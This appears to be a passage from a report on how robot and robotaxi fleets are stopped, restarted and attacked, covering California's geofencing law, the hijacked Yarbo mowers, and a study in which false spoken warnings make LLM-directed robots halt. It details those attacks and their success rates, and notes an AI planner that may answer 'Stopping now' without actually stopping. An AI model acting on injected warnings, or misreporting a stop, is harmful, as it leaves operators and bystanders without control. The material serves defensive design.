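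In San Francisco, the resource the cars shared was a group of remote workers. Suppose a city has ten of them and each request takes two minutes, so they can together answer five requests a minute. If six requests a minute come in during a blackout, the backlog grows by one car a minute and reaches 60 cars after an hour. A car that sends a request then waits 60 / 5 = 12 minutes. If the rate now drops to four a minute, the backlog takes another hour to clear, so one hour of 20% overload causes two hours of delays.

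In practice the backlog may grow more slowly, since a waiting car sends no new requests. But a waiting car can block other robotaxis, which then need help too. Smith saw this in pictures of the San Francisco blackout, and notes that staff may have to free particular cars before the rest can move. A system that handles requests in order of arrival could leave the car at the front of a jam until last.

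Waymo's software update reduces the number of confirmation requests. In the example, if half of them were unnecessary and the update removed them, only three a minute would come in and no backlog would form. But without confirmations, nobody corrects a car that misjudges a dark intersection, and every car with the same software may misjudge it in the same way.

### Pulling over

The right response depends on what has failed and what the car can still do:

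| What has failed | What still works | Suitable response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The connection to the server | Sensors, steering and brakes | Leave the fast road and park, or finish the trip |
| Remote help, because staff don't answer in time | Sensors, steering and brakes | Clear the intersection when there is a gap, then park |
| One sensor | Steering and brakes, with a blind area | Slow down and pull over on a side that the other sensors cover |
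| The main driving computer | Brakes, and perhaps steering, through a backup computer | Pull over if the backup can steer, otherwise brake in the lane with hazard lights on |

Zhu also says that the Wuhan cars should ideally have pulled over to the roadside, and at least one of them had somewhere to go. A passenger named Lu, possibly the man in HK01's report, told Wang Zhen that his car left the main carriageway only after the SOS system responded. The car moved two hours late, either because it needed somebody's permission or because the fault had cleared by then.

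Zhou's ten minutes of fault warnings raise the same question, because ten minutes is usually enough to leave a ring road at the next exit. If the software had detected the problem, it could have used that time to look for a safe place to stop. It may have tried and failed, but nobody has published the car's data.

Latching also needs some adjustment for cars, because a car that must not move until a person resets it will stay in the traffic lane until somebody arrives. A latch would be safer if it ended the trip but still let the car drive slowly to the nearest shoulder. The car could then take no new passengers until someone had checked it.

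When many cars have to stop, they shouldn't all head for the same few parking places at once. An operator could spread the stops over 20 minutes, starting with cars on elevated roads and near hospitals or fire stations, and stop empty cars elsewhere later. Cars without a connection can't receive the schedule, so they would need stored rules for choosing a place and a time.

Staggering the stops is a bad idea if the driving software is dangerous. If 100 cars stop at even intervals over 20 minutes, each drives for ten more minutes on average, which adds up to 1,000 minutes of driving with the fault. The operator therefore needs at least two fleet-wide commands: one that withdraws working cars in an orderly way, and one that makes every car stop as soon as it can without causing a crash.

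### Enough people to clear the road

Some cars will still be stuck, and people have to go and move them. The time this takes is roughly

time to clear = n × r / c

where n is the number of stuck cars, r is the time that one crew needs for each car, including travel, and c is the number of crews. With 100 cars, 30 minutes for each and ten crews, clearing the road takes five hours. To do it in two hours, the company would need 25 crews. Traffic jams make r longer, and the stuck cars cause some of the jams.

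The message telling passengers in Wuhan that help would come in five minutes was probably written for a single breakdown. To reach 100 cars in that time, Baidu would have needed about 100 crews, each already close to a car. A realistic estimate would have helped passengers decide whether to call the police.

Reducing the number of stuck cars is much cheaper. If 90 of the 100 cars can pull over by themselves, ten crews can deal with the other ten in half an hour. The 90 parked cars can wait until morning, as long as their passengers can get out safely.

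Passengers also need a way to reach a person that doesn't depend on the system that has failed. An SOS button that uses the same network as the driving commands may fail when they do. Even with a separate phone line, 100 simultaneous calls will overwhelm a call centre staffed for two or three. In a mass stop, the company could send every passenger the same instructions and keep its staff free for people in danger. The hotline for first responders should have its own staff, so that requests from the cars can't delay a fire crew.

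City first responders have to move some disabled robotaxis, whether or not the city consents. At the March hearing, officials and Waymo agreed that responders were moving too many. Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads San Francisco's emergency department, said the city's responders had become "default roadside assistance" and warned that this could delay help in life-and-death situations.

If 100 cars reconnect in the same second during a restart, they can overload the server again, so each car should wait a random time before reconnecting. The operator can then let them drive again in small groups, starting with cars that are already parked.

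A larger disaster could disable power, phone networks and roads at once. Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that after the blackout, regulators should demand proof that robotaxis would cope with an earthquake. A company could provide some of that proof by cutting the connection to 50 cars on a quiet night, with safety drivers on board, and recording how many park themselves, how long the others block a lane, and how quickly crews reach them.

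## California's order to clear an area, and other legal powers to stop machines

Since 1 July 2026, police officers, firefighters and emergency dispatchers in California have had the power to order driverless cars out of an area. The order, called an emergency geofencing message, goes to the company that runs the cars, and the company has two minutes to pass it on to its fleet. Few laws let outsiders command a whole fleet of machines.

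### How the order works

The state legislature created the power in 2024 through Assembly Bill 1777. Assemblymember Ting's office (2024), which promoted the bill, called it a direct response to problems with driverless cars in San Francisco, and the city's fire department welcomed it. The bill became section 38751 of the Vehicle Code. According to the text on FindLaw, a legal reference site, the order works like this:

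1. An official notifies the company that he or she wants to begin sending geofencing messages. The company has 30 business days to supply the information needed to do so.
2. In an emergency, the official sends a message that identifies a location and states how long the cars should stay away.
3. Within two minutes of receiving the message, the company directs its fleet to leave or avoid the area.
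4. The official can extend the time if the emergency goes on. Otherwise the order runs out.

Step 1 is probably why Ting's office called the geofencing "opt-in". A fire chief who gave notice on the first day might have had to wait until mid-August for the company's instructions, so a department that gives notice only after a fire starts is too late.

The statute defines an emergency as a sudden, unexpected occurrence that requires immediate action to protect life, health, property or essential public services. A street parade planned months ahead wouldn't qualify. The official can send the message by any commonly available method, presumably including a phone call, and can describe the location by address, intersection, coordinates or in another customary way. But the statute sets no default radius around a point such as an intersection. If the official wants 300 metres kept clear and the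 company blocks off 50, robotaxis could stop where the fire engines need to park.

The geofencing duty covers vehicles with no human operator on board, both in tests and in paid service. It also applies to driverless trucks of 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) or more, which are exempt from some other parts of the section, such as the requirement to carry a two-way voice device.

### What has to happen within two minutes

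The two-minute limit applies to the company's direction to its fleet, so the area doesn't have to be empty by then. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, uses the same wording in its final rules, *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*.

Some accounts describe a stricter duty than the statute and rules impose. Used Car News' *State DMV Adopts Autonomous Vehicle Regs* reports that cars "must immediately exit the area". The confusion may have come from the California DMV's own press release, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), which, unlike the statute and rules, isn't binding. One paragraph of the release states that any car inside the zone "must exit", while a later one correctly describes the two-minute duty to direct the fleet.

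The difference matters to a fire crew. Suppose a robotaxi has to drive 600 metres to leave the area and averages 15 km/h in city traffic, so the drive takes 2 minutes and 24 seconds. If the company takes its full two minutes to send the direction, the car leaves almost four and a half minutes after the message. If 60 robotaxis normally enter the area each hour, two more also arrive before the company sends the direction.

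The DMV first proposed a stricter rule, which prohibited driverless cars from operating in the area until the agency that sent the message allowed travel to resume. California DMV's January 2026 draft, *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, shows this wording next to the new text. Stakeholders objected that the rule was inconsistent with the statute and went beyond it. The DMV agreed and adopted the statute's wording, according to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*. It also narrowed its definition of an emergency, which had included "any risk to public safety".

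The objection was a sound reading of the statute, but the change weakened the order. Under the old wording, a company would have been in breach if a car was still driving in the area. Now it seems to comply if it sends the direction on time, even if some cars never receive it. This duty is easier to check, because a server log shows when the company sent the direction, though not whether the street is clear. The company also isn't at fault if a car gets stuck behind a fire engine.

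The change also made the ban end at a stated time, whereas the original version would have lasted until the agency lifted it. If an incident commander at a fire sets one hour and forgets to extend it, robotaxis may return while the building is still burning. But officials would also forget to lift some open-ended orders. If they issued ten a day across a city and forgot one in ten, about 30 outdated zones would build up in a month. To reduce the risk of robotaxis returning too early, a company could call the official ten minutes before an order runs out, at little cost.

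### Penalties

Section 38751 sets no fine for ignoring a geofencing message. Before the DMV can renew or expand a permit, the company must certify that it meets its duties on the emergency phone line, the voice device and access to manual controls, but not those on geofencing. The DMV partly closed this gap in its rules for driverless testing permits, which add geofencing to what a company must certify.

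The DMV can also restrict a company's permit, for instance by reducing the number of cars, the area or the hours of operation, or by requiring a person in the car. In more serious cases it can suspend or revoke the permit. An unreasonable risk of injury is a ground for suspension even if the company has met its geofencing duty, so a company that sent every direction on time could still lose its permit if its cars kept blocking ambulances.

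*California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026) reports on a new California rule that separately fines companies whose vehicles block first responders for more than 30 minutes. That threshold would cover a car abandoned in front of a fire station but not a 20-minute delay to an ambulance, which could easily be fatal.

Companies might also challenge parts of the DMV's rules in court. Inside Global Tech, a legal commentary, argues that federal vehicle safety law may override the state's requirements for car design, such as the voice device. It discusses geofencing separately, as a rule of the road, so the order to clear an area might survive even if a court struck down the design requirements.

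### An order from outside the company

There seem to be no published reports yet of an official using the order, so it is unknown how well it works in a real emergency. Its likely weak points are the steps in delivering the message: from the official to the company, through the company's staff and servers, and over a mobile network to the cars.

Thousands of people across the state may send the order, and the statute sets no method for checking who they are. The 30-day set-up is a good time for the company to give each agency a password or a signing key. If a message arrives without one, calling the dispatch centre back might take a minute, half the time available. If the order covers a single block, it would be better to obey first and check afterwards, because a false order would cause only a few detours. An order covering half the city should be checked first, but the same two-minute limit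 applies.

The official can't reach the cars directly and depends on the company to relay the order. If the company's servers fail, perhaps in the same disaster that made the order necessary, the cars won't receive it. The DMV requires companies applying for a driverless testing permit to use a redundant communications network for monitoring their cars, and to explain what happens if the link is lost or degraded. A direct radio signal from the fire engine would avoid the servers, but every car would have to recognise the credentials of every agency in the state.

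Each company gives officials its own instructions, so if four companies operate in a city, a dispatcher handling a fire may also have to send four messages in four formats. A shared portal would solve this, but the statute doesn't require one.

The company doesn't have to report when its last car has left, so the official has to check the street to see whether the order worked.

Moving cars away makes sense because a robotaxi that stops at the scene can block hoses and ambulances. Stopped cars were the problem during San Francisco's blackout. But a car needs working driving software and an open road to leave, so it can't get out if firefighters have closed both ends of the street.

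The official must then deal with that car individually. The statute requires companies to answer emergency calls within 30 seconds, and the remote operator must be able to immobilise the car, move it as directed or let the official move it. That would be a clear improvement in response time. Jalopnik's *Waymo's Confusion Around Emergency Vehicles Is Only Getting Worse* reports that first responders from Austin and San Francisco told federal regulators they had sometimes waited up to three minutes to be connected.

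A geofencing message is the wrong tool if the driving software is dangerous. Even if an official named the whole city as the area, the cars would have to use the faulty software to drive to the city limits. Section 38751 gives officials no command to halt an entire fleet, but the company can halt it, and the DMV can order it off the road.

### The freeway ban on Waymo

In November 2026, the DMV used its power to restrict a fleet. On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, according to *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026).

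KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) quotes Waymo referring to "recent freeway construction zone encounters" on US 101, which the company says caused no injuries or collisions. The DMV didn't have to wait for an injury or collision, because its rules define an imminent hazard as an operating condition with a substantial likelihood of severe injury unless the DMV acts before it can finish investigating. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* applies the same definition to paid service.

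Under the testing rules, a suspension normally requires 15 days' written notice, but the DMV can act immediately if there is an imminent hazard. The company may demand a hearing afterwards. California's three main ways for an official to stop or redirect driverless cars are:

| Power | Who can use it | How fast | What the cars do | When it ends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Call to the company's emergency line | Emergency officials | An answer within 30 seconds | One car stops or moves as directed | When the official no longer needs it |
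| Geofencing message | Emergency officials | A direction to the fleet within two minutes | Leave or avoid an area | At the stated time, unless an official extends it |
| Immediate permit restriction | The DMV | Five days after the second incident, in Waymo's case | Stay off certain roads, for example | When the company has satisfied the DMV |

Five days is quick for a regulator but far too slow for a fleet that is endangering people now. The restriction is better suited to a systematic fault, which every car with the same software may share. Waymo evidently saw that risk, because it also paused freeway rides in its markets outside California, where the DMV has no authority.

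Unlike the geofencing order, the freeway ban latches, meaning it stays in force until Waymo gives the DMV enough evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. But how well such a ban protects people depends on the check made before it is lifted. Waymo had already stopped freeway rides in May, after its cars drove into construction zones, and had filed a software recall covering 3,871 vehicles. The rides resumed in late July, and similar incidents followed within about three months. The DMV said the incidents had recurred despite an earlier restriction and Waymo's corrective actions.

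A written explanation of the fix is therefore not enough to justify the next restart. The DMV could ask Waymo to send cars with safety drivers through many different freeway closures, including some that its engineers haven't seen in advance. This would show whether the fix works beyond the incidents that prompted it, although passing wouldn't prove that the fault was gone.

### Laws that require a built-in stop

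An order to stop a machine is of little use if the machine can't carry it out, so some laws require manufacturers to build in a stop feature. These laws usually don't give outsiders a right to use that feature.

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which is due to replace an older directive on 20 January 2027, requires most machines to have at least one emergency stop device. The device must halt the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating new risks. The rules also require latching and a separate restart. They closely resemble ISO's and were largely in the old directive already.

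The regulation adds a supervisory function for autonomous mobile machines, which must let a supervisor stop the machine from a distance or move it to a safe position. If several machines work together as one assembly, the stop controls must also be able to halt related equipment that would be dangerous if it kept running. It is debatable whether 500 warehouse carts under one fleet manager form such an assembly. If they don't, a manufacturer could comply by giving each cart its own remote stop, and a supervisor would have to send 500 commands to stop them all. The regulation covers carts and industrial humanoids, but generally not aircraft or ordinary road vehicles, so it doesn't settle how to stop drones or robotaxis.

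Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. Whether a robot's AI planner counts as high-risk depends on its use and whether it has a safety function.

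Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, criticises provisions of this kind because they rarely name the person with authority to halt the system or the circumstances that justify a halt. Most also leave open which end state is safe and who answers for a stop that comes too late or never comes. With robots, it also matters what the stop button is connected to, since halting only the AI planner doesn't stop the robot.

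The United States has no federal equivalent. A member of Congress introduced a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, but Perez wrote on 4 October that Congress had not enacted any federal regime for stopping AI. Congress did require a way to stop moving machines in 1893, when it ordered interstate railways to fit continuous brakes, which let the driver control the speed of the whole train from the engine.

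### Authority, equipment and people who act

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, surveyed 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements for stopping a system. None fully explains how to coordinate the stop, what to preserve or when operation may resume.

Perez also used two language models from different laboratories to classify about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. Nobody stopped the system in roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents kept in the analysis. The models also classified what was missing when a stop had been possible but didn't happen. This was mostly legal or institutional authority for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly the technical means to stop the system for physical harms and AI agents.

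These results depend on how the models interpreted incident reports, which often leave out the details needed to judge whether a stop was possible. But the pattern is plausible for robots. A factory owner already has the right to stop the factory's machines, but needs equipment that does it reliably. Authority is a greater problem on public roads, where the people in danger don't own the machines.

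People may not press a working stop button even when anyone is allowed to. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. According to Perez, riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button next to him, until a transit employee stopped the escalator. The man died ten days later. A public stop button for robots would also not be enough if people didn't recognise the danger or feel responsible for acting.

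Unnecessary stops can also hurt people. A sudden halt on an escalator, for example, can throw riders off balance. The Machinery Regulation accounts for this risk. California's statute requires only that officials reasonably assess how long the emergency will last. They don't have to assess the harm that clearing the area might do, such as sending 50 robotaxis onto an evacuation route.

An order aimed at an AI model could unintentionally stop robots. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Fable 5 didn't return worldwide until 1 July, so any fleet that relied on it as its AI planner would have lost it for almost three weeks.

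Perez proposes an emergency power to interrupt AI at the infrastructure layer, which could mean the data centres that run it. Using this power on a fleet of robots would be safe only if each robot could reach its safe state without the AI model. For example, a humanoid halfway down a staircase with a heavy box would still have to reach the bottom after losing its connection to the model.

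## Attacks that undo a stop or cause a false one

An attacker can restart a robot that somebody has stopped, or stop robots that should be running, and can choose when to do it, whereas a worn brake fails at random. In May 2026, a security researcher took control of other people's robot lawn mowers and said he could release their emergency stop over the internet. In April 2026, two researchers at the University of Haifa reported that a few words of false warning often make a language model halt the robot it directs.

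### A mower steered from another continent

Andreas Makris, a security researcher in Germany, found that he could control strangers' Yarbo robots, which run on tracks and mow grass or clear snow. In *A hacker ran me over with a robot lawn mower*, Hollister (2026) describes testing this for the news site The Verge. Hollister lay down in the path of a 200-pound (90-kilogram) mower in the United States, and Makris drove it onto his chest, then drove it off again. The blades weren't spinning, and the robot was moving in reverse so that its tracks would reach him first.

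Makris also took over robots while they were mowing. No sensor stopped the mower from climbing onto a person, at least in reverse. Hollister reports that an attacker could override the safety features with the robot's built-in commands, so the sensors may have missed the person or a command may have bypassed them.

The evidence about the emergency stop is weaker. Makris told Hollister that another command can unlock the mower after somebody presses its red button, but Hollister doesn't describe trying this. Futurism's *Hacker Takes Over Robot Lawnmower, Runs Over Innocent Man* also presents it as Makris's claim. Sims, in *Your Yarbo lawnmower is a backdoor into your Wi-Fi network*, and Malwarebytes' *Yarbo responds to robot flaws that could mow down their owners* (2026) treat it as established. Yarbo later accepted Makris's core findings, which makes the claim credible, but didn't comment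 on the emergency stop.

Makris tracked more than 11,000 robots worldwide. Fox News puts the number affected at roughly 6,000, possibly because the two figures count different things.

### A stop that software can cancel

If Makris is right, the mower's software could reset the emergency stop. Two designs would allow this. The button may only send a signal to the mower's computer, which stores "stopped" as a value that a later command can change, or it may cut the motor power through a relay that the computer can switch back on. In both designs, anyone who controls the computer can reset the stop.

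A software rule against remote resets would not have solved the problem, because Makris had the root password. An attacker with that password has full control of the computer and could delete the rule.

A latching hardware circuit with a local reset would have behaved differently:

1. The owner hits the button, which locks in place. Its contacts open, and the safety relay cuts the power to the tracks and blades.
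2. The attacker sends the unlock command. The computer may even report that the mower is ready, but it has no connection that could close the relay.
3. The attacker orders the mower to drive. The motor controllers receive the order, but the motors have no power.
4. The owner releases the button and presses a reset on the mower. Power returns, and the mower waits for a start command.

Even with step 4, the mower could set off while the owner is standing next to it, because the attacker controls the computer that sends the start command. The owner should disconnect the mower from the network before resetting it. A 20-second delay in the relay, with a warning sound, would also give the owner time to step away.

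A local reset is somewhat less convenient than a remote one. Wayne Yu, an owner whose mower Makris had located, told Hollister that walking down his steep garden to the machine hurt his legs. But somebody has to be at the mower to press its stop button, so resetting it there rarely requires another walk. Remote resets are easier to justify when a lost signal caused the stop, because nobody may be near the robot.

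The circuit would also do nothing until somebody pressed the button. If an attacker started thousands of mowers while their owners were indoors, most owners would not press theirs.

### One password for the whole fleet

Every Yarbo robot had the same root password, and if an owner changed it, the next firmware update changed it back. GCVE's *Persistent undocumented backdoor access in Yarbo robot* (2026), a public vulnerability record, describes hidden remote access that owners couldn't disable in the settings and that survived a factory reset.

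A shared password is a common-cause failure, and an unusually likely one, because every robot contains a copy. Suppose that each robot has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of somebody extracting its password. If all 11,000 passwords are different, attackers gain access to about 11 robots a year. If they are all the same, a single extraction opens the whole fleet, and the chance of at least one in a year is

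1 − 0.999¹¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.998%

A server that controls a fleet must check both who is connecting (authentication) and which robots that person may command (authorisation). Giving each robot its own password helps only with the first check. Yarbo's cloud service lacked the second, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7368* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute. Anyone with a valid customer login could reach every robot, so one stolen login would still have exposed the fleet even if the shared passwords had been removed.

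CISA's *Yarbo Android/iOS Mobile Application and Cloud Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency, also warns that attackers could send operational commands to the fleet. MITRE's *CVE-2026-10557* (2026) credits one of the flaws to another researcher, Markus Lassfolk of the security company Truesec. CISA's entry in that record, dated 12 June, lists no known exploitation.

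Other robot makers have had similar problems. Unitree said that hackers obtained the management key for an outside remote-access service and used it to change programs on customers' robots (Axios, *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product*, 2025). The company said that newer models, such as its Go2 robot dog, were unaffected. But *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (IEEE Robotics and Automation Society) reports that the Go2 is vulnerable to a different exploit, and that Makris was concerned that a British police force had begun testing the robot. *Des tondeuses Mammotion pouvaient être piratées à distance* (Olivier, 2026) reports 14 flaws in the services of another mower maker, Mammotion, some of which allowed remote control.

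### The fixes and the remote access Yarbo kept

Makris published his findings on 7 May without first giving Yarbo time to fix the flaws. He had found no security contact, and customer support had described the remote access as a safe feature for diagnosing faults.

In a statement the next day, Yarbo's co-founder Kenneth Kohlmann called the core findings accurate and apologised (Yarbo, 2026). The company had temporarily disabled the remote diagnostic connections, reset the root passwords and restricted some server functions that required no login. It planned to keep remote access for authorised staff, but they would need the owner's permission, and the company would gradually begin to log their sessions.

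The Verge (2026) reported that Makris hadn't yet been able to check whether the changes locked him out. He welcomed the direct contact with Yarbo and its new security centre. But TechRadar's *Attack of the AI lawnmowers?* reports that neither he nor Hollister found the first measures convincing, and points to the remote access Yarbo had kept.

Kohlmann went further on 11 May, telling Hollister (2026), in *Yarbo says it will remove the intentional backdoor*, that Yarbo would remove remote access from its robots, although this would take some time. Owners who wanted remote help could then install a temporary, one-time connection. In a later update, Yarbo said that each robot now had its own credentials and that users could command only robots they owned or had permission to use. If this works as described, it closes the gap that INCIBE recorded. Hollister thought Makris might check the changes,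 but there seems to be no published result.

Yarbo hasn't said in its updates whether a network command can still release the emergency stop. Far fewer people should now be able to send one, but a stolen login or a new flaw could still let an attacker do so. Requiring a hardware reset at the mower would keep it stopped even then.

### A false warning in the robot's ear

A denial-of-service attack usually overloads a computer with traffic until it can't work. Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots*, study one that needs only a few words. The attacker gets a false safety warning into the robot's audio input, and the language model halts the robot because the warning seems genuine. If many robots use the same online service to turn speech into text, somebody who tampers with that service could halt them all at once.

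The study tested four vision-language models, which take both images and text: Gemini-3-Flash, GPT-5-Nano, InternVL3.5-38B and Qwen3-VL-32B. Each model directed a simulated home robot. It received a computer-generated picture of a room, a task such as fetching a baby's bottle, the conversation so far and a transcript of the microphone audio. It then chose one of 25 actions, including stopping, alerting a person and acknowledging a message. The false warnings were 15 short phrases in English or Chinese.

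Without any defence, the models halted the robot after 9.6% to 40.4% of the warnings, compared with less than 0.5% of trials when there was no warning. The most effective phrases worked much more often:

| Warnings heard | Gemini-3-Flash | GPT-5-Nano | InternVL3.5 | Qwen3-VL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | 74.2% | 64.6% | 38.3% | 70.0% |
| The same one three times | 80.0% | 59.4% | 29.2% | 43.3% |
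| Three different ones | 98.3% | 95.6% | 79.2% | 90.0% |

Steinberg and Gal suggest that the models treat different warnings as independent evidence of the same emergency, much as safety engineers do when two sensors agree. But these warnings all came from one attacker through one microphone, so their agreement was not evidence of an emergency.

The models mostly ignored warnings about hazards a camera could have shown, such as a spill. Warnings of a fault inside the robot were more effective, because the models had no motor readings to check them against.

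The models didn't get used to false warnings. In four-turn conversations, undefended Qwen halted the robot in 87.0% of the turns with a warning, compared with 28.2% in single-turn tests.

A less cautious model wouldn't solve the problem. When Steinberg and Gal tested a version of Qwen without its safety training, the halt rate rose only slightly, from 13.8% to 14.5%. They conclude that the weakness comes from the model's general tendency to follow instructions.

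The study used no physical robots. Newer models may be better at recognising false warnings, but they still couldn't tell from a transcript alone whether the words came from a frightened person or a loudspeaker.

### What the defences cost

Steinberg and Gal tested seven sets of instructions for the model, including one that told it simply to trust the audio. The table gives averages over the four models for the five most effective phrases. "Any disruption" counts false alerts and unnecessary acknowledgements as well as halts. The last column is inferred from the wording of each instruction, not measured.

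| Instruction to the model | Halts | Any disruption | Genuine warning it could miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust the audio | 67.6% | 72% | None intended |
| Act only on a registered voice | 57.8% | 70% | One from a visitor |
| Check that the camera picture agrees | 30.6% | 50% | One about something out of view |
| Continue cautiously and ask the operator | 24.2% | 53% | One that needs an immediate halt |
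| Reason through four checks first | 22.0% | 42% | One that fails a single check |
| Ignore warnings in the audio | 11.7% | 41% | Almost any |
| Wait for three warnings within five seconds | 9.1% | 41% | A single shout |

The study reports the response rate to genuine hazards for only one defence, an instruction to ignore the audio. Under that instruction, all four models responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards, and GPT-5-Nano responded to 0.6%. Steinberg and Gal write that every defence that reduced the attack's success also made the models less responsive to genuine hazards. Without figures for the other defences, readers cannot tell which one offers the best compromise.

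The registered-voice rule had little effect because the models received only text and couldn't recognise a voice. Qwen still halted in 94% of trials. The audio system has to identify the speaker before the text reaches the model.

Telling Qwen to ignore the audio reduced its halts to 10% of trials, but it still lost its turn in most trials by replying that it had heard the warning and wouldn't act on it. Halts and lost turns together disrupted 98% of trials. About two-thirds of trials were disrupted even without an attack, so the attack added only 31.5 percentage points.

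Steinberg and Gal recommend moving safety decisions out of the language model, for example to hardware interlocks or a separate classifier. They didn't test these measures, but a hardware stop button at least doesn't depend on the model's judgment.

### Who may stop a robot, and who may restart it

Requiring proof of identity to trigger a stop can block the person best placed to help. A visitor who sees a child's sleeve caught in a gripper has no badge or registered voice. An employee may need five seconds to find a badge, and a robot moving at 2 m/s travels 10 metres in that time.

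Suppose a site has four real emergencies a year, and in one of them the nearest person is a visitor or a delivery driver. If the stop requires a badge, that person can't use it. Letting anyone press it might lead to 50 false stops a year. At ten minutes each, the site would lose a little over eight hours of work, which most sites should accept.

The common answer is to let anyone stop the machine next to them, require authentication for remote stops, and make every reset difficult. Of these measures, the difficult reset would have helped in the Yarbo case. Authenticating remote stops would not have kept Makris out because he was sending drive commands, which also need authentication and authorisation.

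How a robot should respond to a spoken warning depends on whether a voice counts as a local signal. A shout usually comes from somebody nearby, but a loudspeaker can imitate one, and a remote attacker could insert the same words into the robot's speech transcript. If every spoken warning causes a latched stop, an attacker can halt the robot with a few words, and staff have to walk over to restart it.

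A better design is for a cart to latch (stay stopped until reset) only when somebody presses a button, and to pause briefly after a spoken warning. The pause lets its safety-rated sensors check its surroundings and gives a person time to reach the button. If an attacker triggers a five-second pause every 30 seconds, the cart loses a sixth of its working time. A robot arm that may be holding somebody shouldn't resume on its own after a shout, because its sensors might not detect that the person is trapped.

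### Signing the permission to move

A robot that accepts remote stops needs a way to reject forged messages. The sender can use a secret key to calculate a code from each message, and the robot checks the code before it obeys. Unlike the checksum that protects a warehouse's safety messages from interference, this code is practically impossible to calculate without the key. But if every robot holds the same key, anyone who extracts it from one robot can command the rest, as with Yarbo's shared password.

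With digital signatures, an attacker who takes a robot apart finds nothing that helps forge a message. The central controller signs each message with a private key, and the robots hold only a public key, which can check signatures but not create them. Each message also needs a sequence number so that robots can reject a valid message that an attacker recorded and sent again.

A robot with a wrong clock or an outdated key may reject a genuine stop command that the controller has signed, and keep running. If the controller instead signs the heartbeat that permits motion, the same fault makes the robot stop. The person pressing the stop button doesn't have to authenticate, because the press only interrupts the heartbeat. An attacker can't restart the robots with a false heartbeat unless they have taken over the controller or the robot's own safety computer.

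### An attacker who wants the fleet idle

An attacker who only wants the robots to stop can block the radio signal, because the robots halt when they receive no heartbeat. Signing the heartbeat doesn't prevent this, since blocking the signal requires no key.

Difficult resets make this attack more damaging. If a worker needs two minutes to inspect and reset each cart, resetting a fleet of 500 takes almost 17 hours of work. Five workers would need three hours and 20 minutes, and the attacker could then interrupt the signal for another second.

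Interference does much less damage if the carts can resume by themselves after a short gap in the heartbeat. To make this safe, the first signed heartbeat after the gap should include the state of every stop button. If no button was pressed and all of them are connected, the carts can continue. If somebody pressed a button during the interference, that button stays locked down and reports the press once its own connection returns. Until then, the carts it covers remain stopped. If the interference continues, the whole fleet must wait while staff look for the source.

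Signing stop messages doesn't prevent an attacker on the warehouse floor from pressing the buttons. Somebody who presses one cart's button every minute stops 60 carts in an hour. If a site has ten zones with one button each, ten presses stop everything. Requiring a badge would prevent some of this, but it would also prevent a visitor without one from stopping the robots in a real emergency. It is better to leave the buttons open, record each press, and point a camera at each button. The attacker has to be there in person and can be caught.

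A stolen key for the remote stop is especially dangerous because the thief can use it from anywhere. Giving each zone its own key limits how many robots a thief can stop with one stolen key, and the operator must be able to cancel that key quickly. None of these keys should also permit a reset.

Repeated false stops can also make staff check less carefully before a restart. If an attacker causes three a day and the site has one real emergency a year, staff will reset the robots about 1,100 times a year, only once after a real danger. Steinberg and Gal warn of a similar effect when robots keep alerting people for no reason. A worker who has found an empty aisle hundreds of times may stop looking, and could restart the robots while a colleague is trapped. After several unexplained stops in one day, a supervisor should find the cause before allowing another restart, even if this keeps the fleet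 idle longer.

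## Stop commands in the software between an AI planner and its robots

A stop command can fail even without an attacker. Several programs, often from different companies, run between an AI planner and a robot's motors, and each can delay a message, lose it or change its meaning. Most of these programs exist to assign tasks, and a stop command sent through them depends on all of them working.

### From a typed "stop" to the motors

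Suppose a supervisor sees a robot heading for a colleague and types "stop everything" to the AI planner. The planner calls a tool through a connector. In many systems, the connector follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for linking language models to other software. The connector passes the request to the fleet manager, which sends it to a gateway for each robot maker. Each gateway translates the request into that maker's commands. On the robot, a controller receives the command and directs the motor drives, the electronics that feed current to the motors.

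| Link | How the stop can go wrong | What shows that it arrived |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI planner | It is busy with a long answer, or takes "stop everything" to mean "finish this round first" | A call to the stop tool, not a written reply such as "Stopping now" |
| Tool connector | It has crashed, or the stop waits behind an unfinished tool call | A result that names this particular stop |
| Fleet manager | It ends the current tasks and then assigns new ones, or leaves out a robot that has just joined | A list of every robot it sent the stop to |
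| Vendor gateway | It translates "stop" as "pause after this step", or checks for new commands only once a second | An answer from the robot, not from the gateway |
| Robot controller | A drive command sent before the stop arrives after it | A report of a stopped state, with a time later than the command |
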